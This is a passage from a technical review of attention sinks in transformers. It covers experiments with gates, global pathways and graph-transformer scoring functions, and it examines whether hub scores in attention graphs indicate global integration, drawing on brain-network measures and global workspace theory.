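Gates replace only the no-op. If some sinks send a shared signal, a model with gates still needs a way to send it. Fesser and colleagues tested this by adding a separate global pathway to a vision transformer. In each layer, the pathway forms a weighted average of all the tokens and returns it to each of them:

$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_G\, x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \gamma_i\, W_P\, g$$

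The weights $\pi_j$ sum to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to $g$. The factor $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of $g$ token $i$ receives. Since $g$ isn't a token, it can't receive attention.

They first tried the pathway on the task in which a small model has to send one token's content to all the others. The pathway made no difference by itself, and the most attended token in the second layer still received 91% of the attention. They then added a penalty to the training loss for any part of the attention update that all tokens share. That token's share fell to 6%, and the error barely changed (0.144, compared with 0.140). Replacing $g$ with its value from another sequence shifted the output towards that sequence's content, so the pathway had taken over the broadcast and the attention graph no longer had a hub.

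Fesser and colleagues then trained four versions of ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads. They counted a sink whenever at least 90% of the tokens in a head gave at least half their attention to the same token. They called a sink no-op if its value vector was at most a fifth as long as the average for other tokens, and broadcast-like if it was at least half as long. The last two columns show how well a simple classifier can label the regions of an image from the patches' vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

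| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast-like sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gates, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

Gates eliminated the no-op sinks but led to about 40 times as many broadcast-like ones. Adding the pathway and its penalty removed 86% of these. Fesser and colleagues interpret this to mean that once heads can switch off, sinks mostly carry shared signals, and the pathway takes over much of that role.

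However, even 3.80 sinks per image is only about 1% of the 368 heads counted, and the ordinary model had hardly any sinks to lose. Under a stricter rule, which requires every token to attend to the sink, the ordinary model had at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image. The increase in broadcast-like sinks is more robust, as it appears under every version of the rule that Fesser and colleagues tried.

Calling these sinks broadcast-like may also be wrong in a gated model, because the classification uses the length of the value vector and the gate acts afterwards. A gated head could attend mostly to a token with a normal value vector and then close its gate, sending nothing to the other tokens. Without gates, an idle head would need a sink with a short value vector, and the count would include it as a no-op. Some of the 3.80 could therefore be idle heads. Measuring the heads' outputs after the gate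 would settle this.

The accuracy results don't show which of the three best models is better. Each row is a single training run. In a separate set of experiments with three runs per design, the ordinary model's Pascal VOC score had a standard deviation of 0.016 between runs, larger than the combined model's 0.009 lead over the ordinary model. The two models with the pathway also started from a different initial setting. The clearest result is that the model with the fewest sinks was the worst on all three tests, so removing sinks is a poor goal in itself.

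The experiments with three runs per design also included registers. Registers and gates made little difference to ImageNet accuracy, which averaged between 69.1% and 69.5% for every design. But the Pascal VOC score rose from 0.438 to 0.499 with registers, to 0.480 with gates on each coordinate, and to 0.522 with both. (These scores come from a different test procedure, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) Registers and gates therefore seem to improve the vectors of individual patches, and each helps somewhat even when the other is present.

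### A small test with no clear result

In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of gates using models with about 1 million parameters that they trained on a laptop. The models read sequences of 96 symbols and had to predict each next symbol and find the value that belonged to a given key. The first token received 31.6% of the attention without gates and 26.1% with them.

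This difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs. In three runs of the ungated model that differed only in random seed, the first token received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention. The strongest sink among the gated runs was stronger than the sinks in two of the three ungated runs. Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

The gates had so little effect because they were mostly open. Their average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. After only 1,500 training steps, the heads had not learned to switch themselves off. The test shows that adding a gate has little effect if the model doesn't learn to close it, but it provides little evidence about gates that do close.

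Changing the training objective had a much clearer effect. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model only to answer the question at the end, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.9%, and the three runs were within half a percentage point of each other. Evenly spread attention under a causal mask would give the first token 4.4% in a text of this length, so these models had essentially no sink. A head that must produce useful outputs at every position seems to need a sink more than one whose output matters only at the end.

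Rizwan and colleagues also say that the sink didn't help with retrieval, since accuracy was about the same with it (32.0%) and without it (33.3%). But a model that picked a value from the text at random would score 25%, so neither model had learned the task well enough to show whether a sink would help.

### Changing only the scoring function

Sigmoid attention changes how scores become weights, and gates act after the weights are computed. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) studied the earlier step, where the head computes the scores. The experiments used graph transformers that treat each atom of a molecule as a token and predict a number for the whole molecule, which had about 23 atoms. These models have no causal mask and no first token.

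One of these models, GRIT, uses softmax but doesn't score pairs of atoms with a dot product. It adds the query and the key, multiplies the sum by a learned vector that describes how the two atoms are connected, and takes a signed square root. It limits each coordinate to between 0 and 5 before combining the coordinates into one score. When Bismuth replaced this scoring method with the usual dot product and left the rest of the model unchanged, the sink rate rose from 0.09 to 0.68.

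The sink rate here is the largest share of heads in any one layer that have the same atom as their sink. The threshold is again 0.3, about seven times the even share. Small language models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on texts of 23 tokens.

The change also made the model much less accurate, raising its average error from 0.064 to 0.373. Poor training is unlikely to explain the model's sinks, even though its training loss had not levelled off. Without information about how the atoms were connected, the two scoring functions gave nearly the same error (0.542 and 0.543), but the sink rate was 0.21 with GRIT's function and 0.53 with the dot product. GraphGPS, a different model that uses dot products, matched GRIT's accuracy when it had an extra node connected to every atom, and its sink rate was still 0.56.

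A dot product grows in proportion to the length of the key, so an atom with a very long vector can take almost all the attention, whereas GRIT's score levels off. When Bismuth doubled the length of one atom's vector, the atom became a sink in up to 38.8% of heads with the dot product, but in at most 0.2% with GRIT's function. A 32-fold increase raised GRIT's figure to only 1.3%. Removing the limit of 5 made GRIT more sensitive to very long vectors, but its normal sink rate rose only to 0.11, so the limit isn't the main reason it has so few sinks.

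Bismuth also checked whether the molecules themselves prevent sinks, by proving an upper limit on the received attention $s_j$ of any atom $j$:

$$s_j \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{m_j},\ \ \lambda_r + (1-\lambda_r)\,\frac{b_r}{n},\ \ \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}\right\}$$

The first term concerns symmetry. If $m_j$ atoms, including $j$, occupy equivalent positions in the molecule, the model must treat them alike, so none can receive more than $1/m_j$ of the attention. In a ring of eight identical atoms, each gets an eighth. The second term concerns distance. Here $b_r$ is the number of the molecule's $n$ atoms that lie within $r$ bonds of atom $j$, and $\lambda_r$ is the largest share of attention that any atom gives to atoms more than $r$ bonds away. The third term depends on $\Delta$, the largest gap between the highest and lowest scores that any atom assigns. In a molecule with 23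 atoms, a sink at the 0.3 threshold requires a gap of at least 2.24.

Symmetry and distance ruled out a sink in at most 5.1% of heads, because real molecules are rarely symmetrical and the models attended to distant atoms. GRIT's scores could also differ by more than 2.24 in every layer. GRIT could therefore form sinks but rarely did. Giving it an extra node to use as a sink left its sink rate at about 0.10.

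Finally, Bismuth removed all attention to the atom that received the most, and compared the resulting error with the error after doing the same to a random atom. A ratio of 1 means the hub mattered no more than a random atom. For the last column, Bismuth also scaled up the remaining weights to sum to 1, as happens in eviction.

| Model | Sink rate | Ratio, attention removed | Ratio, weights rescaled |
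|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.09 | 2.06 ± 0.79 | 1.35 ± 0.62 |
| GRIT with dot products | 0.68 | 1.22 ± 0.43 | 1.23 ± 0.46 |
| GraphGPS | 0.42 | 1.01 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| GraphGPS with an extra node | 0.56 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

Removing the most-attended atom roughly doubled the error compared with removing a random atom, but only in GRIT and close variants that kept its scoring function. In the models with strong hubs, the hub hardly mattered. This fits the view that these sinks are no-ops, and suggests that hub scores may not identify important tokens. The evidence is weaker with rescaled weights, where GRIT's error ratio could plausibly be 1. The ratio also doesn't show how much either removal increased the error, and GraphGPS may tolerate both because its atoms exchange information along bonds as well as through attention.

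Bismuth concludes that sinks are a property of dot-product attention rather than of transformers. The experiments do show that softmax isn't sufficient to produce sinks, since GRIT's weights also have to sum to 1 and it has no sink. But they compare the dot product with only one other scoring function, in 10-layer models and only on small molecules. It is also unclear how often GRIT's heads need to write nothing, or how they do so without a sink.

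As molecules grew larger, the attention on GRIT's most-attended atom rose from 7.4 to 16.1 times an even share. GRIT's sink rate fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but the threshold stayed at 0.3 while the even share shrank, so the fall doesn't necessarily reverse the trend in language models. The study also can't test whether sinks prevent over-mixing, because the atoms' vectors showed little sign of becoming alike in any of the models, with or without sinks.

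## Whether a hub in the attention graph shows global integration

In Bismuth's graph transformers with strong hubs, removing the most-attended atom did little more harm than removing a random one. A neuroscientist might expect it to do much more, because brain-network research treats hubs as places where information from different systems comes together. Whether a strong hub in an attention graph is evidence that a model integrates information globally depends on what makes the same inference reasonable for brains.

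### How brain research identifies hubs

The nodes of a brain network are regions. Shanahan (2012) explains in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* that researchers trace or image the physical pathways between regions, record them in a matrix, and analyse the matrix as a graph. Other studies build functional networks, in which an edge connects two regions whose activity is statistically related.

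The simplest hub score is degree, the number of nodes that a node has links to. Buckner, Sepulcre and colleagues (2009), in *Cortical hubs revealed by intrinsic functional connectivity*, used it to map highly connected areas of the human cortex. Another score, betweenness, measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. *A graph representation of functional diversity of brain regions* gives the formula

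$$B_i = \sum_{j \ne k} \frac{n_{jk}(i)}{n_{jk}}$$

where $n_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths between nodes $j$ and $k$, and $n_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that run through node $i$.

To find out whether a hub connects different systems, researchers first divide the network into modules, groups of nodes with many links inside the group and few outside it. They then compute the participation coefficient

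$$P_i = 1 - \sum_{s} \left(\frac{K_{is}}{K_i}\right)^2$$

where $K_i$ is the node's degree and $K_{is}$ is the number of its links to module $s$. A region with 12 links scores 0 if they all go to one module, and 0.75 if three go to each of four modules. *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* gives the usual cut-offs. A hub that scores up to 0.30 is a provincial hub, which mainly serves its own module. One that scores between 0.30 and 0.75 is a connector hub, and one above 0.75 is "kinless", with links spread so evenly that it belongs to no module in particular. Neuroscientists associate global integration with connector hubs.

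A rich club is a group of hubs with more links to each other than their degrees alone would produce. The rich-club coefficient is the share of possible links that exist among nodes with a degree above $k$:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)}$$

Here $N_{>k}$ is the number of such nodes and $E_{>k}$ is the number of links among them. Nodes with many links are likely to link to each other by chance, so *Rich-Club Organization Disturbances of the Individual Morphological Network in Subjective Cognitive Decline* divides the coefficient by its value in 1,000 random networks with the same degrees. A ratio above 1 over a range of $k$ indicates a rich club.

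There is good evidence that these hubs are central to the brain's wiring. According to the review *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, about 69% of connection paths in the human brain involve rich-club regions, and simulated damage to the links between those regions reduces the network's efficiency more than other simulated damage. *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* found a rich club in macaques that linked five communities of regions. The club's members were often at the centre of star-shaped patterns, much like BOS in an attention graph. Some rich-club regions seemed to specialise in attracting signals and others in dispersing them, so link direction matters in brains too.

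Degree can mislead even in neuroscience. *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks* (Power, Schlaggar and colleagues, 2013) argued that a region's degree in a functional network can reflect the size of its community instead of a hub role. In a community of 200 regions whose activity rises and falls together, each region has 199 links without connecting any systems. A region with 10 links to each of four small communities has only 40 links but is a better candidate for an integrating hub. Power and colleagues instead looked for regions that take part in several subnetworks and for places where several systems lie close together. The two methods agreed with each other but identified different regions from earlier studies.

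The causal mask creates a similar problem in attention graphs because it gives early tokens large column sums regardless of their role in the computation. In both cases, a high score can result from how researchers built the graph.

### Brain measures applied to BOS

The participation coefficient helps with community size but not with BOS. Suppose a text has 100 tokens in ten passages of about equal length, and in one head every token gives most of its attention to BOS. If we keep only the strong edges between different tokens, the graph is a star centered on BOS. The table compares the star's scores when we ignore edge direction and when we follow the direction in which information moves.

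| Measure | Direction ignored | Direction followed |
|---|---|---|
| Links to BOS | 99 | 0 |
| Links from BOS | 99 | 99 |
| Pairs of other tokens joined through BOS | 4,851 | 0 |
| Participation coefficient of BOS | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
| Global efficiency of the graph | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Global efficiency is the average of 1 divided by the shortest distance between two nodes, counting pairs with no path as 0. BOS connects no pair of other tokens, because the causal mask prevents it from receiving anything from them. If the calculation ignores direction, though, BOS counts as a relay for all 4,851 pairs. The participation coefficient is high whether or not direction is ignored, because it depends on how evenly BOS's links are spread over the passages, and BOS sends its vector to all of them.

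Keeping every edge doesn't help, because every token is then linked to every other, so all degrees are equal and every pair is one step apart.

Lee correctly describes the first token as having "maximal out-degree" but "trivial in-degree". He suggests that training encourages a model to route surplus or stabilising information through this token. But the first token never receives information from other tokens, so it can't pass any on.

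If BERT's two [SEP] tokens both have links to every other token, their rich-club coefficient is 1, but this gives no evidence of a rich club. Any random network with the same degrees must also link these two nodes, so the ratio of the observed coefficient to the random one is 1. The tokens might still look like a rich club because they give most of their attention to themselves and each other.

### The global workspace and the connective core

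In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for a shared workspace. In 2006, Shanahan built a computer model in which the workspace is a network of artificial neurons. Rival groups of neurons push the network towards different patterns, and it broadcasts the winning pattern back to all of them. The competition then starts again, so many parallel processes produce a series of single states. The model used these states to rehearse the consequences of a simulated robot's actions.

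Shanahan (2012) proposes that a "connective core", a small set of hubs that are central to the whole network and richly connected to each other, plays the same role in animal brains. He argues that the core broadcasts activity to the rest of the forebrain, lets any two processes influence each other without a direct connection, and is where coalitions of processes compete. One of his examples is Betty, a crow that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to retrieve a bucket of food. To do this, she had to combine her knowledge of bending materials with her knowledge of using tools to get food. On his account, the sight of the wire can influence the core, which spreads that influence widely enough for both kinds of knowledge to become active and join a coalition.

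The core has limited capacity, and Shanahan argues that the winning coalition takes all of it. Rival coalitions then can't use the core to exchange information, which prevents the animal from trying to act on incompatible plans at once.

Shanahan also explains that the pattern of connections in a brain is good evidence of how influence flows, because one region needs a direct connection to influence another directly. On the internet, by contrast, packets of data can take different routes to the same place, so the cables reveal little about who is communicating with whom.

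Even so, the wiring only makes the core suitable for its role. In Imperial College London's *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, Shanahan writes that his theory needed both network topology and neural dynamics. Later, *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain* estimated the directed flow of information between brain regions in 1,003 people, at rest and during seven tasks. It identified the workspace with a "functional rich club" common to all eight conditions, then tested the importance of those regions by removing them from a model of the whole brain.

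An attention weight is weaker evidence than a nerve pathway, because it doesn't show what the attending token receives. BOS also has none of the three functions of Shanahan's core in the usual sense. It sends out a vector that is the same in every text, it can't carry influence from one token to another, and no tokens compete to determine its content. Softmax makes tokens compete for attention, but separately for each attending token in each head, so different tokens can win at the same time.

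### What an integrating hub has to do

To integrate information as a workspace does, a hub token must collect information from several specialised sources, hold content that depends on those sources, and send that content widely. Other parts of the model must then use the content. The table applies these conditions to the tokens that most often become sinks.

| Token | Collects from several sources | Content depends on them | Sends it widely | The model uses it |
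|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS in a causal language model | No | No | Sends a fixed vector | Some models depend on the fixed vector |
| Delimiter with a massive activation | Little in early layers | Hardly | Sends a nearly fixed vector to later tokens | Possibly as a tag |
| Delimiter without a massive activation | Yes | Probably | To some later tokens | Unclear |
| [CLS] in a vision transformer | Yes | Yes, in later layers | Mostly in early layers | As a summary of the image, but unclear for patches |
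| Register | It can | Unclear | In some heads | Unclear |

BOS fails the first two conditions because of the causal mask, so it can't be an integrating hub in an ordinary language model, however high its hub score. [CLS] comes closer, but in the models Fesser and colleagues studied, it was mainly a hub in the early layers, before it had collected much information. A classifier can read the final [CLS] vector, so the token is useful for collecting information, but this doesn't show that the other tokens receive that information.

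The table also shows why "broadcast" needs a careful definition. In their abstract, Fesser and colleagues define a broadcast sink as one that "aggregates and redistributes global information", and a sink that did this would meet the first three conditions. But the broadcast-like sinks they tested in pretrained models sent mostly the same signal for every image, so calling a sink "broadcast" doesn't show that it meets the second condition.

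The clearest content broadcast in their experiments doesn't show integration either. It occurs in the small model that had to copy one token's content to all the others, where the source token sends its own content and doesn't need to collect anything. Their global pathway comes closer to integration because it combines all the tokens, but it never appears in the attention graph.

The term "specialised sources" is also hard to apply to tokens. Brain regions do different jobs, but the same heads and feed-forward blocks process every token, so tokens differ more in content than in function. A full stop that summarised a sentence would integrate information about that sentence, but it would be less like a workspace that connects vision, memory and movement.

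### Studies of the shape of attention maps

Some studies use the shape of the attention graph without examining what information its hubs pass to other tokens. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used it to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They kept [CLS] and [SEP] as ordinary nodes, removed edges below a series of thresholds, and recorded how the graph changed, using features such as the number of edges, loops, and connected components (groups of tokens joined by some path).

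For the sentence "There is snowing today.", one head in BERT's first layer attended mostly to the next token, so its strongest edges formed a chain. A head in the ninth layer attended mostly to [SEP], so its strongest edges formed a star. One of the main features, 1 minus the average weight of the strongest edges that connect all the tokens without forming a loop, can't distinguish a chain from a star. If every such edge has a weight of 0.9, both score 0.1. Other features can, such as the distance between a head's attention pattern and a pattern in which every token attends only to [SEP].

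Two words that both attend strongly to [SEP] belong to the same connected component, even though neither has received information from the other. The number of components can therefore depend more on the strength of the sink than on communication between words.

The graph features still improved classification. On a test set of English sentences, the predictions of a simple classifier built on an untuned BERT had a correlation of 0.08 with the correct answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used all the graph features reached 0.42. For a BERT model trained on the task, the features raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.57.

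A sink can help with prediction without integrating anything. If a head tracks a grammatical relation and attends to [SEP] when the relation is absent, the star around [SEP] will be stronger in sentences that lack the relation. The strength of the star would then carry information about the sentence, even if [SEP] contributed a zero vector. Cherniavskii and colleagues don't claim that [SEP] is a workspace, and their results give no reason to think it is.

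Other researchers exclude attention to sink tokens, as Vig and Belinkov did with GPT-2's first token. Either choice may suit its purpose, but a graph measure computed with the sink isn't comparable with one computed without it.

### Graphs in which the nodes are heads

Attention heads are arguably closer to specialised processes than tokens are, and some researchers use them as the graph's nodes. In *Looking Inside LLMs* (October 2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues recorded each head's queries while a model answered 400 reasoning questions, averaged them over each answer, and measured how closely every pair of heads varied together across the questions. They kept the strongest 25% of these links, as neuroscientists do when building a functional network.

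They then asked whether the result was a small-world network, in which nodes form tight clusters but short paths still connect the whole graph. Their index is

$$\text{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $C$ measures how often a node's neighbours have links to each other, $E$ is global efficiency, and the denominators come from random graphs with the same degrees. Among six models, those that gave the correct answers a higher probability also had a higher index. On the easier questions it ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.2 1B to 1.82 for Qwen3 14B. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose during training as the model's predictions improved. These are only correlations, and larger or longer-trained models differ in many other ways.

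A high index would not be evidence of a token hub, because BOS isn't a node in this graph. The links also contain almost no information about sinks, because they compare queries and don't record which token a head attended to or what it output. Huang and colleagues also subtract each head's average query before comparing heads, which removes any constant component that helps the queries match a sink's key.

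One result goes against the idea that important components are connector hubs. Each head was given a "bridge score", a version of the participation coefficient. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had bridge scores at or below the median, compared with 37% of the rest. Important heads therefore tended to concentrate their links in a few communities. Community size could explain some of this, because a head in a very large community will tend to have most of its links there. Community size also explained some of the variation in degree in functional brain networks.

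Huang and colleagues tested the scores by removing weights from models while protecting high-scoring heads and layers, which worked better than competing methods. However, protecting heads by their scores alone wasn't enough. When they removed 70% of the weights from Qwen3 8B with a standard method, perplexity was 30.1 when they removed the same share everywhere, 20.1 when they used both head and layer scores, and 40.1 when they used only head scores. The network position of individual heads is therefore a poor guide by itself to which parts of the model matter for its performance.

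Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring integration. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every step of an answer. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step required both heads together and how much was available from either one. Heads that scored high on the first kind of information relative to the second were most common in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. Removing such heads from a Gemma 3 model lowered its accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing heads with the opposite profile lowered it least.

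Here a sink can affect the results even though it isn't a node. A head that attends to a sink with a short value vector has a short output, so its output lengths partly reflect when it used the sink. Two heads that attend to the sink at the same steps could therefore appear to share information. The study rescales each head's record to a standard size, but this doesn't change when the head attends to the sink. Comparing the results with and without the steps at which a head mostly attends to the sink would show how much the sink affects them.

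### How to test a hub for integration

A sound test of a token hub would start with the graph and end with the model's output:

1. Compare the hub score with a causal baseline. For measures such as betweenness, one option is to shuffle each token's weights among the tokens it may attend to. This preserves the mask and how concentrated each token's attention is, but removes any preference for particular tokens.
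2. Weight each edge by what the token contributes to the head's output, including its direction, and keep the direction of information flow.
3. Recompute the graph without the sink.
4. Swap the hub's value vectors between inputs while keeping the attention weights fixed.
5. Measure the effect on the output, and compare it with the effect of changing an ordinary token in the same way.

The third step changes only the measured graph, so it avoids the damage caused by removing the token from a running model. In the four-token example, we remove BOS, scale up the remaining weights, and again leave out the row of the token that can attend only to itself. "The" and "cat" then each receive 0.46 of the attention, compared with 0.42 under uniform attention. The graph therefore has no clear hub apart from BOS.

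Swapping values can also show whether a hub combines several sources or passes on only one. Suppose we tell a model that Anna has the red key, then that the red key opens the shed and the blue key opens the garage. After a line break, we ask what Anna can open. The correct answer is the shed. It becomes the garage if Anna has the blue key instead or if the keys open the opposite doors, but it stays the shed if both facts change.

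We can replace the line break's value vectors with those from each changed prompt. The table shows the answer we would expect if the model relied on whatever information the line break carried.

| What the line break carries | Vectors from prompt with a different key | Vectors from prompt with doors reversed | Vectors from prompt with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | Shed | Shed | Shed |
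| Which key Anna has | Garage | Shed | Garage |
| What each key opens | Shed | Garage | Garage |
| Both facts, or the answer | Garage | Garage | Shed |

Only the last row would be evidence that the line break combines the two facts. The effect might be partial, because later tokens can still attend to the original sentences. The test would therefore measure how much the probability of each answer changes across many prompts.

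Passing this test would not establish a global workspace. A line-break token could integrate two facts for one question without competing for limited capacity or influencing most of the model. A model could also have something like a workspace in patterns spread over many tokens' residual streams, with no hub in its attention graph. Researchers would have to look for those patterns in the representations.

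### A constant hub could still regulate communication

The best argument for taking raw hub scores seriously is that a hub can affect communication between tokens even if it carries no information itself. When a token's attention weight on BOS falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the weight left for other tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.5, whatever the BOS value vector contains.

Hubs in the brain can also have a regulatory role. Gordon, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *Three Distinct Sets of Connector Hubs Integrate Human Brain Function*, found three sets of connector hubs that became active in different tasks and had different effects when artificially removed. They suggest that the sets may separately support control of sensory and motor functions, emotional functions, and control functions themselves. In Shanahan's connective core, too, excluding rival coalitions is as important as broadcasting the winning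 one.

This argument shows that a sink can matter, but it also implies that a high hub score is evidence of restricted communication, which is the opposite of global integration. If a head puts 0.9 of every token's attention on BOS, it moves little information between the tokens of the text.

Any change in BOS's attention weight comes from the other tokens, so BOS doesn't control when communication is restricted. It is more like the "off" position of a switch that each attending token sets separately in each head. By contrast, the activity of a regulating brain region changes with the task.

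Many heads could still switch together, for example by all reducing their attention to BOS when a problem requires information from distant parts of the text. That would be a global form of regulation, and the heads' weights on BOS would vary together. An average hub score discards this variation. To test whether it matters, researchers could fix each head's weight on BOS at its average and rescale the other weights so that they all sum to one. If the model's predictions hardly changed, the timing of the switching would be unimportant.

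Gated models are another reason not to use the hub score to measure regulation. A model whose gates can switch off each head for particular tokens can regulate communication at least as precisely as one with a strong sink, but its attention graph would show little sign of this.
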